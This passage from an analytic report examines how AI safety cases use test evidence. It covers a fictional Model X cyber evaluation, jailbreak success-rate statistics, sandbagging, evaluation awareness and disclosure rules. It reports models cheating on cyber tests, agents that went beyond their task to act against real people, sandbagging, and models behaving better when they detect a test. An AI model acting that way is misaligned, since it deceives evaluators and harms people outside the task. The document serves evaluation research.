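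*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) is closer to the medical approach and makes that comparison itself, but it applies to scientific discoveries made with AI. Its framework matches the wording of a claim to the evidence behind it. At the lowest level, a researcher may say that an AI system proposed a possible mechanism if it is plausible and fits the existing literature. To say that a finding can support a new drug, the researcher needs evidence of safety and effectiveness, and outside validation. The framework also considers how direct a test was, how independent it was of the AI system that produced the claim, and whether there were failures or counterexamples.

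A safety case could also match the evidence it requires to the claim being made. A sound record of one test is enough to support "Model X solved none of the tasks", but "Model X cannot carry out a serious cyberattack" needs much more evidence. Someone would still have to set the thresholds for safety claims, because the framework leaves them to each field.

A third scheme grades how well a test is reported. After consulting 23 experts, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed, in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist of 28 questions for developers' reports on chemical and biological tests. A reader marks each item as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. McCaslin and colleagues stress that the marks do not measure the quality of the test. A developer could earn full marks by describing a poor test in detail, although readers could then see that it was poor.

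Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used the checklist in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to assess reports for three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly for being unusually detailed for their time. For its best-documented test, the Gemini report at least partially met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, while the Opus report met 11 of 23. None of the three reports contained a sample question, full details of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or specific conditions that would prove the conclusions wrong.

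Such omissions can hide important results. The o3 report gave both o3 and its predecessor, o1, a score of 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used an easier format in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers asked for all the correct answers to each question, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

### A full record for Model X

The developer of Model X could announce only that the model "solved 0 of 300 tasks". A full record would look more like the table below. Both the model and the details in the table are fictional. The last column is an estimate of what a typical published report would contain. "No" marks the three items that Reed and colleagues could not find in any report, and other items that STREAM's checklist has no question about. Reports may have improved since 2025, and reports on cyber tests may differ from those on biology.

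| Field | Entry for Model X | In a typical report? |
|---|---|---|
| Result | No task solved in 1,500 attempts | Yes |
| Claim | The bottom claim only: Model X solved none of the 300 tasks in the test | Partly |
| Version | A hash of the model file, identical to that of the released model | Partly |
| Set-up | Full prompts; customer tools on; refusal safeguards off; five attempts per task, two hours each | No |
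| Coverage | 140 tasks on websites, 90 on networks and 70 on encryption; none on deceiving employees | Partly |
| Sample task | One complete task with its solution | No |
| Comparison | Human professionals solved 210 tasks under the same time limit | Partly |
| Tester | The developer's security team; an outside firm watched 30 tasks of its choice | No |
| Scoring | A program checked the answers; engineers read 60 logs, chosen at random, and found two crashes | Partly |
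| Raw records | 1,500 numbered logs, each tied to a line on the score sheet | No |
| Integrity | Hashes of all the logs, which the outside firm received on the day of the test | No |
| Grounds for withdrawal | A solved task, or a sign that a safeguard had blocked the model | No |
| Expiry | Any change to the model or its tools | No |

With this record, a reviewer can find a problem that the score alone doesn't show. The engineers found crashes in two of the 60 logs they read. At that rate, about 50 of the 1,500 attempts crashed, and each would have counted as a failure by the model. The developer should search the remaining logs for crashes and repeat any attempts that crashed before anyone relies on the score of zero. The reviewer can also see that the testers were employees and that the outside firm watched only a tenth of the tasks.

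Some entries may be too dangerous to publish. For example, a complete hacking task could help a criminal. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give these details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the public report.

Filling in every field does not guarantee quality. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which describes a system for combining published test results, acknowledges that an accurate entry can pass the system's checks even if it omits something more important. The coverage entry for Model X would still be accurate without its last four words, but readers would no longer learn of the gap.

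## Whether the test method fits the claim

Even a complete and honest record shows only what a model did during a test. To use the result in a safety case, the developer has to work out which capability the harm requires, choose a proxy task that also requires it, score the model on that task and draw a conclusion about real use. The method fits the claim only if every step is sound.

### How each step can fail

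The harm in the Model X case is a serious cyberattack, such as one that shuts down a hospital's computers. The developer assumes that a model must be good at finding software weaknesses to carry out such an attack. But a model with a stolen password could log in and delete patient records without finding any weakness, and a test of that skill would not detect this danger.

The 300 tasks may also be too tidy and too short to represent a real intrusion, which can take weeks. More realistic tests can be dangerous to run. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber test in which AI agents had internet access, because real attackers have it. In a few runs, the agents went beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access, and had resumed most testing by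 October 2026. Such controls make a test safer, but a low score may then partly reflect the tools the model lacked.

A test score can understate or overstate a model's ability. AISI once accidentally set up a cyber task that was impossible to solve, so failing it was not evidence of inability. A model can also score well without having the ability. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked tried to cheat on some of its cyber tests, for example by searching the internet for solutions. AISI's staff read the transcripts to keep cheating from inflating the published scores. For an inability claim, an inflated score is the safer error. But testers who record a cheating attempt as a failure may miss that the model could have solved the task honestly.

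Even a correct score on a good task applies only to the conditions of the test. Customers might give Model X more time, better tools or hundreds of attempts, and they might find better ways to use it during the year the safety case covers.

### Construct validity in published tests

Construct validity is how well a test measures the property it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for properties that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Construct validity differs from reliability, which is how consistent the test's results are. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) applied both ideas to AI companies' safety policies, which use test scores and other indicators to estimate a risk that nobody can measure directly. If the developer of Model X repeated its 1,500 attempts and got zero again, the test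 would look reliable, but the tasks might still measure the wrong skill.

The largest review of the problem is *Measuring what Matters*, by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025). They began with 46,114 papers published at six leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search for benchmarks (standard tests) of language models left 2,189 papers, and an AI model narrowed these to 522. Then 29 experts read the papers and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each, a reviewer recorded what the benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks and scoring it used, and what its creators concluded.

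Nearly every paper had a weakness. About 78% defined the property they wanted to measure, but almost half of those definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and 53% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid.

The review shows that researchers often fail to justify their tests, but not how many of the tests measure the wrong thing, because a benchmark may be valid even if its creators never explained why. The reviewers also had to use judgement, and two of them who assessed the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, which probably include many of the tests that matter most for safety cases.

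In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings, leaving out eight benchmarks with technical problems. If two benchmarks measure the same property, they should rank the models in a similar order. Benchmarks of the same general ability, such as reasoning or knowledge, mostly did, but they agreed about as well with benchmarks of other abilities. Safety benchmarks often produced rankings with little in common, even when they had the same stated purpose. For refusal of harmful requests, detection of unsafe content and bias, many of the correlations were close to zero or negative.

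In one analysis of how similarly tests rank models, a shared scoring format was about twice as strong a predictor as a shared concept. Model rankings on BBQ, a widely used bias test, were closer to those on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. A typical BBQ question describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that you can't tell from the passage. A model that picks the man may be prejudiced, or it may just reason badly. A developer who reports a better BBQ score as evidence of less bias could therefore be reporting better reasoning.

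Desai and colleagues caution that a concept such as bias may have several separate parts, in which case two good tests could disagree. They also included only tests with a single question and answer, so their results don't transfer directly to long hacking exercises, but their method does. The developer of Model X could run a range of models on its 300 tasks, on another set of hacking exercises and on ordinary programming tests. If the models ranked differently on the 300 tasks than on the other hacking exercises, the developer would have to explain why before relying on the score.

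### Comparing attack success rates

Claims about safeguards often rest on an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which attackers get a harmful answer. Attackers usually use "jailbreaks", which reword a request or change a model's settings to get round its safety training. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of these rates are meaningless. For a fair comparison, the two rates must estimate comparable quantities, and each must be a valid measurement of its own quantity.

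One study reported a success rate of 89% for a new jailbreak and 31% for an established one. The researchers gave the new method 392 tries at each request and counted the attack as successful if the most promising answer was harmful. They gave the established method only one try per request. Even if each try had only a 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries would be 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

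Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition alone by sending 160 requests to Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, without any jailbreak. With 50 tries per request, at a setting that made the answers more varied, the success rate was 83%. Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model, and less than 60% for most of the others. The two teams used different systems to judge success, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Newer models may resist repetition better, but the arithmetic applies to any model whose answers vary.

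The requests may be harmless. The 160 included questions about how to succeed on adult dating apps and how subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of ten requests meant to break rules on political activity clearly violated OpenAI's policy. A model that answers such questions would seem unsafe on this measure, although a reasonable person might see nothing wrong with its answers.

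Errors by the judge, which is often another AI model, can also create a difference where none exists. Let *a* be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is then

*t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*).

Suppose attackers succeed half the time against two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of the answers from each correctly. On the first system, it recognises 90% of the successes but counts 30% of the failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, it recognises 76% of the successes and counts 16% of the failures as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. The second system looks much safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on it. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend that testers report the judge's error rates separately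 for each system and each type of attack.

Their criticism doesn't apply to red-teaming that only looks for weaknesses. A single harmful answer refutes the claim that nobody can get past a safeguard. A developer needs a valid attack success rate only to claim that successful attacks are rare or that a new safeguard has made them rarer.

### Why a low score may not show inability

Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Suppose Model X can solve just one of the 300 tasks and has a 1% chance of doing so on each attempt. Testers who made five attempts would miss this ability 95% of the time, but an attacker willing to make 392 attempts would almost certainly succeed. Prompts also affect results. Desai and colleagues compared some of their rankings with those of HELM, an earlier benchmark project.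 On four benchmarks the rankings barely agreed, with an average correlation of 0.25, probably because HELM included worked examples in its prompts. Only three models appeared in both projects, so the figure is very rough.

Users also keep finding better prompts and tools after release. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case with a buffer for a year of such improvements and some additional training. Once the system exceeds the buffer, the developer has to write a new case. The Model X case also covers a year, so its test would have to show what skilled users could get out of the model by the end of that year.

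Sandbagging is a harder problem because the model underperforms deliberately. AISI had tested more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of the findings, reports that models could sometimes sandbag when testers prompted them to, but that there was no evidence yet of models doing so spontaneously. In December 2025, AISI published the results of an auditing game in which it evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging. Such exercises are useful for safety cases because a clean result from a detection method means little until someone has measured how often the method misses a model that is sandbagging.

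A model would have more opportunity to sandbag if it could tell tests from real use. This ability, called evaluation awareness, is becoming common. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

Anthropic measured evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from November 2026. An AI judge scored transcripts of automated safety audits from 1 to 10, partly using readouts from inside the model. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. Of the transcripts, 43% reached that score, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that the company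 gave little or no estimate of how this awareness had changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, a reader knows that the audit results may be biased but can't correct for the bias.

Two experiments suggest that the bias can go either way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after the researcher added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a quick study of a single task, and its results are tentative.

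Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models reacted to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six behaved less well in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was in a test did not change its performance significantly. Telling it what the test was for shifted performance substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. This may explain the result with Fable 5.2, because the added line also hinted at the purpose of the test.

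Both experiments concern how well models behave, and neither shows a model hiding an ability. They are still relevant to inability claims because they show that the test setting can change what a model does. A reviewer of the Model X case therefore cannot assume that the model was trying to succeed when it failed a task.

### What black-box tests can support

Black-box testing checks a system's outputs for given inputs without examining how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, write that black-box methods such as random testing and red-teaming "deliver very low confidence" when developers apply them to AI models. They compare this with aircraft software, for which testing is only one of several checks. The target for catastrophic failures may be fewer than one per billion hours of flight, which nobody could confirm by watching the aircraft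 fly.

Bloomfield and Rushby also prefer arguments from design to arguments from probability. A civil nuclear reactor can't explode like an atomic bomb, because its core doesn't contain enough of the right material. That is a much stronger reason to rule out such an explosion than a calculation that it is very unlikely. For AI systems, they recommend adding a "guard", a simpler and well-understood component that checks what the AI does as it runs. For Model X, the guard could be a separate program that blocks connections to any computer the customer doesn't own. The safety case would then rely less on the test score and more on the guard, which engineers can examine line by line.

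Evaluation awareness strengthens the case against relying on black-box tests. People can generalise from a sample only if it resembles the rest. If a model behaves differently in tests, running more of them only gives a more precise estimate of how it behaves in tests. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder, partly for this reason. It also cites Casper and colleagues' argument that a rigorous audit requires more than black-box access.

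A developer can reply that a rough test is enough when a model is below the dangerous level by a wide margin, because even a large error in the test wouldn't change the decision. If a model can't write a working 20-line program even with an expert's help, the developer doesn't need a precise measurement to conclude that it won't bring down a power grid. Google DeepMind uses a margin of this kind between tests. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the company sets "alert thresholds" below its critical capability levels. If a model stays under the alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next round of testing will not reach the critical level.

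This reply is convincing only if the developer can show how far below the dangerous level the model is. A score of zero on 300 hard tasks doesn't show that distance, because a model that narrowly failed them all gets the same score as one that made no progress on any. The developer also needs easier tasks that increase in difficulty up to the level of a real attack. It can then compare the results with the model's everyday work. If Model X wrote excellent software for customers but failed beginners' hacking exercises, sandbagging or a broken test would be a more likely explanation than inability.

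The reply also works only for models far below the dangerous level. AISI describes offensive cyber capabilities as improving rapidly, so fewer new models will be that far below it. For a model near that level, the developer would need evidence from inside the model, or a guard or other protection that doesn't depend on how the model performs in a test.

### Theories: a middle way

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* separates the "measured" claim, which describes a test's result, from the "useful" claim that the safety case needs. For instance, aircraft software engineers may report that they tested every part of each decision in a program and found no errors. The useful claim is that the program contains no unreachable code. The step from the measured claim to the useful one relies on a "theory", a standard argument about what the test can show and under which conditions.

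A theory is separate from any particular safety case, so experts can debate it once and developers can then reuse it. Ideally, in Bloomfield and Rushby's view, somebody has approved it in advance. A reviewer then checks whether the theory applies to the system in question and whether the developer has met its conditions. (DeepMind's scheming case cited no outside theory, so its reviewers had no such conditions to check.)

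As a compromise between prescribing a method and leaving the choice entirely to the developer, a regulator could approve several theories without requiring any of them. A developer that followed one would only have to show that it had met that theory's conditions. A developer with a better method could still use it but would have to justify it from the beginning.

A theory for the Model X tests might start from the measured claim that a model solved none of the tasks. The useful claim would be that the model can't carry out any of a listed set of attacks on its own, with listed tools, in the year after release. The theory could allow this step under the following conditions:

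- **Coverage:** Outside security experts have broken each listed attack into steps, and the tasks test every step that an attacker can't avoid.
- **Calibration:** People who have carried out such attacks in authorised exercises can solve at least some of the tasks under the same conditions.
- **Working equipment:** Another AI system has solved some of the tasks with the same software, which proves that the software can register a success.
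- **Elicitation:** The testers have switched off the refusal safeguards. The model has as much time and as many tools and attempts as an attacker could afford, and further work on the prompts no longer improves its results on easier tasks.
- **Sandbagging:** The testers have used a detection method with a known error rate and found no sign of deliberate underperformance.
- **Margin:** The model also fails tasks that are much easier than the listed attacks, so a year of better prompts and tools is unlikely to close the gap.

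The fictional record for Model X would not meet these conditions. None of its tasks involved deceiving employees, so the developer would have to remove such attacks from the list and narrow the top claim to match. Human professionals solved 210 of the tasks, but the record doesn't show whether any of those professionals could carry out a serious attack. Five two-hour attempts are too few if customers can leave the model running for days. The developer also reported no easier tasks and no check for sandbagging. The reviewer would have good reason to reject the conclusion even if everything in the record is accurate.

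Even with a theory, someone has to decide what "much easier" means and how many errors a detection method may make. A theory can also go out of date, since a method that detects sandbagging in one generation of models may fail on the next. Approval of a theory would therefore need an expiry date. With a theory, though, experts could settle these questions openly before a company has a release that depends on the answer.

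### Methods for three types of claim

Different claims require different theories. The table below matches three common types of claim to suitable methods and lists the main conditions for using them.

| Claim | Suitable methods | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Inability: the system cannot cause the harm | Tasks graded from easy to realistic; comparison with people of known skill; study of the model's internals if it is near the dangerous level | Strong elicitation; tasks that cover every necessary step; a check for sandbagging; a margin for later improvements |
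| Effective safeguards: attackers cannot get past the protections at a cost they could afford | Red-teaming; measurement of attack success rates; monitoring after release | Skilled and motivated attackers with realistic budgets; requests that are really harmful; a judge with known error rates; new tests when attack methods change |
| No worse than a baseline: the system is at least as safe as an older version or a human process | Side-by-side trials on the same tasks; comparison of incidents after release | A baseline that is itself acceptably safe; equal attempts and scoring; a tolerance set in advance; enough trials to detect a difference that matters |

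The claim about safeguards mentions cost because no current safeguard is perfect. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* notes that every system AISI had tested by December 2025 was vulnerable to some kind of bypass. Between two generations of models, the time AISI's experts needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours. That is a large improvement, but a criminal group or a hostile state could easily spare a few hours of expert work. A developer therefore has to say which attackers the safeguards are supposed to stop.

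Comparing a system with a baseline seems easier when a flaw in the test affects both equally, but evaluation awareness may affect them differently. If a new version recognises tests more often than the old one, as Mythos 5.2 apparently does, that alone may make it look safer or less safe. The developer would have to measure how much this awareness affects each version's behaviour before treating a difference in scores as a difference in safety.

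## Whether outsiders can repeat or inspect the evidence

A theory for the Model X tests is only useful if someone outside the company can check that the developer met the theory's conditions. The developer might wrongly believe that it switched off every refusal safeguard and that it counted every attempt. An outsider can check by running the test again, designing a new study of the same skill, or reading the records of the original test. People loosely call all three "reproducibility", but each needs different materials and reveals different mistakes.

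### Rerunning, repeating and inspecting

An outsider reruns a test by applying the same tasks, scoring rules and settings to the same model. A rerun can expose a fluke, an invented score or a report that left out unfavourable attempts. But it will also repeat any flaw in the test. For example, if one of the 300 tasks is impossible, Model X will fail it every time.

In a fresh study, the outsider writes new tasks for the same skill. If Model X also failed 200 hacking tasks from another team, the developer's choice of tasks would be a less likely explanation for its score of zero. If the results disagreed, the cause could be hard to find because so much would differ between the two tests. Common methods would make it easier to find. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls for shared ways to understand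 AI systems across borders. The network has ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan and the European Union.

An outsider who inspects the evidence reads the logs, the scoring program and the score sheet without running anything. This can reveal crashes, cheating or near successes behind a score of zero, but not runs that the developer deleted.

| Material | To rerun the test | To do a fresh study | To inspect the records |
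|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and prompts | The originals | A definition of the skill, to write new ones | The originals |
| Scoring rules | The original program or instructions | A definition of success | The original program and every score it gave |
| Model version | The same version, in working order | The same version, in working order | A hash that ties the logs to the version |
| Tools | The same tools in the same state | The tools that customers will have | A list of the tools and logs of their use |
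| Sampling settings | The same settings | Any settings that a user could choose | A note of the settings |
| Number of runs | At least as many | Enough to detect the skill | A log of every run, including discarded ones |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, writes that outside checks can confirm a developer's claims, add an independent method or supply missing expertise.

### Why the same test can give different results

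A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. In a two-hour hacking task, one different word near the start can lead the model to take a different approach. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* concludes that running a test once is not enough to declare the system verified.

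Chance matters a lot when an argument depends on a score of zero. Suppose Model X has a 1 in 1,500 chance of success on every attempt. The probability that it fails all 1,500 attempts is (1 − 1/1,500)¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 37%. An outside firm that reran the whole test would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one success. The developer could therefore report zero and the firm a solved task without either being dishonest or making a mistake.

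Tools can also make results vary. A model that can search the web during a test may find a page in June that did not exist in May. Anthropic avoided this problem in one evaluation by giving the model a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents. Vishwarupe and colleagues mention this as a sign that reproducible tests are possible.

The developer may also update or withdraw the model. If a rerun after an update gives a different score, the reviewer can't tell whether the update or chance caused the difference. Once the developer withdraws the old version, outsiders can no longer rerun the test and can only inspect the records.

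A developer can avoid this by keeping a working copy of every version that a safety case covers. For Model X, that means keeping copies for at least the year after release. Anyone can keep a copy if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), but the weights of many of the most capable models are not published.

### What developers disclose

The broadest measurements come from a yearly index of how transparent AI companies are. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main models. Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

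A company earned a point for a reproducible test only if it had published the code and prompts. Twelve of the 13 companies published results of capability tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released enough for others to reproduce them. Only four published results of risk tests at release, and only IBM's were reproducible. Three published results on how well their safeguards worked, but none of these were reproducible. No company disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers could not tell whether a model had been trained on the answers.

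The average fell from 58 in 2024, but this exaggerates the decline because Wan and colleagues replaced or rewrote all but nine of the questions and made several stricter. Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. The figures concern models from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and practice may have changed since. The index also counts only public disclosure, so a developer that gave all its tests to a government institute in confidence would get no credit on these questions.

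Developers can meet STREAM, the reporting checklist for chemical and biological tests, without publishing everything. It covers the threat, the design and scoring of the test, elicitation, the model's results, a comparison such as human performance, and the interpretation. A developer has to report the exact model version, the active safeguards, the number of runs and the uncertainty of the results. It also has to state which scores would count for or against a dangerous capability, and whether it chose them before the test. In an invented example by McCaslin and colleagues, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% on a laboratory test would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert skill. A higher score would be only weak evidence of danger and would lead to more testing.

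All this information has to be in a single document, so readers don't have to search for it. To make the scoring consistent, McCaslin and colleagues had five people score two real reports and then clarified the wording. But they acknowledge that others may be unable to replicate even a very detailed report, because the model, software or test may be private.

Reed and colleagues marked the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against 23 criteria. Each of 16 criteria was at least partly met by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. Developers could have improved their reports by copying one another. For a virology test, only Google DeepMind gave a margin of error, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores. Reed and colleagues compared Google DeepMind's results with published expert scores and found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three tests and may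 have matched them on three more. However, the experts had answered a harder version of the virology test.

These marks involve judgement, although at least two people assessed most of the tests and the companies had a chance to object. Reed and colleagues' impression is that reports have become more detailed over time, but three reports from one spring can't confirm this.

### Are the most important claims the hardest to check?

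In May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues at the University of Oxford argued that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the least reproducible. They call this an "evidential inversion", because researchers elsewhere in machine learning usually have to disclose more when they claim more. They mainly mean claims that a model is safe enough to release or that its safeguards are adequate. A test score is easier to reproduce, but it does not justify a release by itself.

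They list five types of safety claim and the materials they consider typically missing. The claims in the table are illustrations, not results from real models.

| Claim | What a reviewer needs | What is typically missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses 94% of harmful requests | The requests, the judging method, the scoring rules and the model version | The requests, the instructions to human judges and the reason for the pass mark |
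| Training cut toxic answers by 80% | The training settings, the model that graded answers in training, the test software and the original model | The grading model and the test software |
| A red team found no dangerous help with weapons | The team's procedure, the danger threshold and the scope of the test | The procedure and the reason for the threshold |
| The model resists 99% of jailbreaks | The jailbreaks, the model's written principles, the scoring rules and the tested version | The jailbreaks and the scoring rules |
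| The model poses a low risk to critical infrastructure | The scope, the method, the scoring rules and the judges' qualifications | A clear method and access for independent testers |

The researchers based this table on their own judgement, not on a count of how many claims in a published sample anyone could reproduce. In another table, also based on their judgement, they rate the reproducibility of ordinary image-recognition research as "high" and that of overall conclusions about a model's risk as "near zero". The measurements they cite come from other people, including the Transparency Index and the research on attack success rates by Chouldechova and colleagues.

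The index supports part of their argument, since 12 companies published capability results and only four published risk results. Wan and colleagues suggest a commercial reason, which is that good capability scores help to sell a model, whereas reports of risk could expose the company to lawsuits. Reproducible tests were also more common for capabilities (two companies) than for risks (one) or safeguards (none), but the differences are too small to show a trend. Some of the inversion may be unavoidable, because a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons is both more important and more dangerous to publish than a test of arithmetic.

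Vishwarupe and colleagues' main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment. AISI and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, a British research centre, published their own evaluations. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider this the most cooperative disclosure on record at the time. But they write that Anthropic redacted key sections of its risk assessment and relied heavily on internal methods, and that outsiders could not reproduce the results behind its safety claims.

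The example shows why it helps to distinguish between the kinds of checking. AISI evaluated the model's cyber capabilities itself, so readers had evidence that did not depend entirely on Anthropic's tests, but they still could not rerun those tests or read the full records. Vishwarupe and colleagues do not list the missing materials claim by claim, so their example shows that gaps remained but not how much each one weakened Anthropic's conclusions.

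### Three levels of disclosure

Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to set rules for papers that make safety claims. Authors would list each claim, say exactly which system they tested and in what setting, and assign the claim to one of three levels of disclosure.

Public disclosure is the default. Authors release the prompts, code, scoring rules and model version, along with instructions for rerunning the test. If publication would create a serious risk, they can use controlled disclosure, showing the material to independent reviewers in confidence. Restricted disclosure is for material that even those reviewers can't see. Authors must then explain why reviewers can't see it and limit the claim to what the evidence can support. They may mention the result as background but can't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release.

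For the most sensitive material, controlled review would require a panel of five to seven people from universities, government AI institutes and independent evaluators such as METR. Members would step aside if they had written a paper with the authors in the past five years. They would work in a secure environment, keep no copies and publish a statement of 200 to 500 words. In an invented example, a panel accepts the claim that a model gives no dangerous help with weapons on 2,400 prompts, but notes that the AI judge disagreed with human judges on about 8% of a sample, that the test didn't cover the model's use as an agent, and that nobody had checked whether the model could tell it was being tested.

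The rule that developers must narrow their claims when outsiders can't inspect the evidence gives them a reason to accept review, because secrecy prevents them from claiming as much as they want. The rule makes sense only for reassuring claims. If the developer of Model X announced that secret tests had shown the model to be dangerous, the secrecy would not be a good reason to ignore the warning.

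### The levels applied to Model X

Suppose that 40 of the 300 tasks copy the control system of a real power company, and that a contract forbids the developer to show them to anyone else. The developer could divide its evidence as follows:

| Evidence | Level | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, settings, scoring program, results for each type of task, and a sample task without dangerous details | Public | Anyone |
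| The other 260 tasks with their solutions and logs, and access to the tested version without refusal safeguards | Controlled | A confidential panel |
| The 40 tasks that copy the power company's system | Restricted | Nobody outside the developer |

The developer can still report that Model X failed all 300 tasks, but its argument has to rest on the 260 that the panel can examine. The side-claim becomes "Any model that can carry out a serious cyberattack can solve at least one of the 260 tasks." This is harder to defend than the original, because a model that can attack power grids might succeed only on the 40 tasks that only the developer may see. The developer would therefore have to exclude attacks on power grids from the top claim or find tasks that it can share.

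The panel also wouldn't have time to check everything. Five attempts at each of 260 tasks produce 1,300 logs. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take more than 200 hours, but Vishwarupe and colleagues allow 40 to 60 hours for a whole submission. The panel would have to read a sample, search the rest with software and rerun only a few tasks.

A conference can reject a paper but can't stop a company from releasing a model, so the rule would affect releases only if the board or regulator that receives the safety case also applied it.

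### Secrecy versus checking

Publishing a test can help attackers, who could, for example, directly use a list of successful jailbreaks. AISI summarises a proposal by its Canadian counterpart for maximum transparency with "selective disclosure", under which evaluators explain their aims and methods but withhold hazardous data. Developers can also publish a sample question without the name of the pathogen, as OpenAI has done, so that readers see how hard the test is but learn little that would help them cause harm.

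Some outside testers already get controlled access for more dangerous tests. In April 2026, OpenAI gave SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, access to two unreleased versions of GPT-5.5 for about a week, with the filters on biological content switched off. SecureBio found that the model was among the best on its tests of expert biological knowledge and scored above every human expert. This was a new study with SecureBio's own tests, so OpenAI did not have to publish anything dangerous. But a week is a short time to search for hidden abilities, and the version a company releases may differ from the ones outsiders tested.

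Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models, a problem known as contamination. If Model X had been trained on them, it might solve a task from memory, and the test would no longer measure its skill. For an inability claim, this would usually cause a false alarm rather than false reassurance. A model that recognised a published task could also work out that it was being tested.

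Evaluators can publish one example and keep the rest private. SecureBio holds back some of its tests and plants "canary strings" in others, according to the newsletter *Five Things* (mattsbiodefense, 2026). A canary string is a sequence of characters that appears nowhere else. If a model can complete the string, the file containing it was probably in the model's training data. The public can't rerun a test protected in these ways, so someone trustworthy has to inspect it instead.

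Developers may also want to protect trade secrets. The prompts and tools that draw the best performance out of a model are commercially valuable, but a reviewer needs them to judge whether a low score is due to poor elicitation. Reed and colleagues suggest treating them like dangerous details, with an independent party vouching for the testing. Financial auditors already work this way with confidential accounts. Brundage (2026) and a large group of co-authors write that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than company accounts, consumer products or food supply chains.

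A weakness of confidential review is that the public has to trust the reviewers. Few people have the right expertise, and some of them have ties to the companies. Reviewers might also be too lenient or leak what they see. To address these risks, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose fixed terms, conflict-of-interest rules and logs of who opened which file. A reviewer's right to publish also matters, because a company could otherwise quote only the favourable parts of a review. SecureBio issues its own report alongside the company's where disclosure is appropriate, and corrects it publicly if it finds an error.

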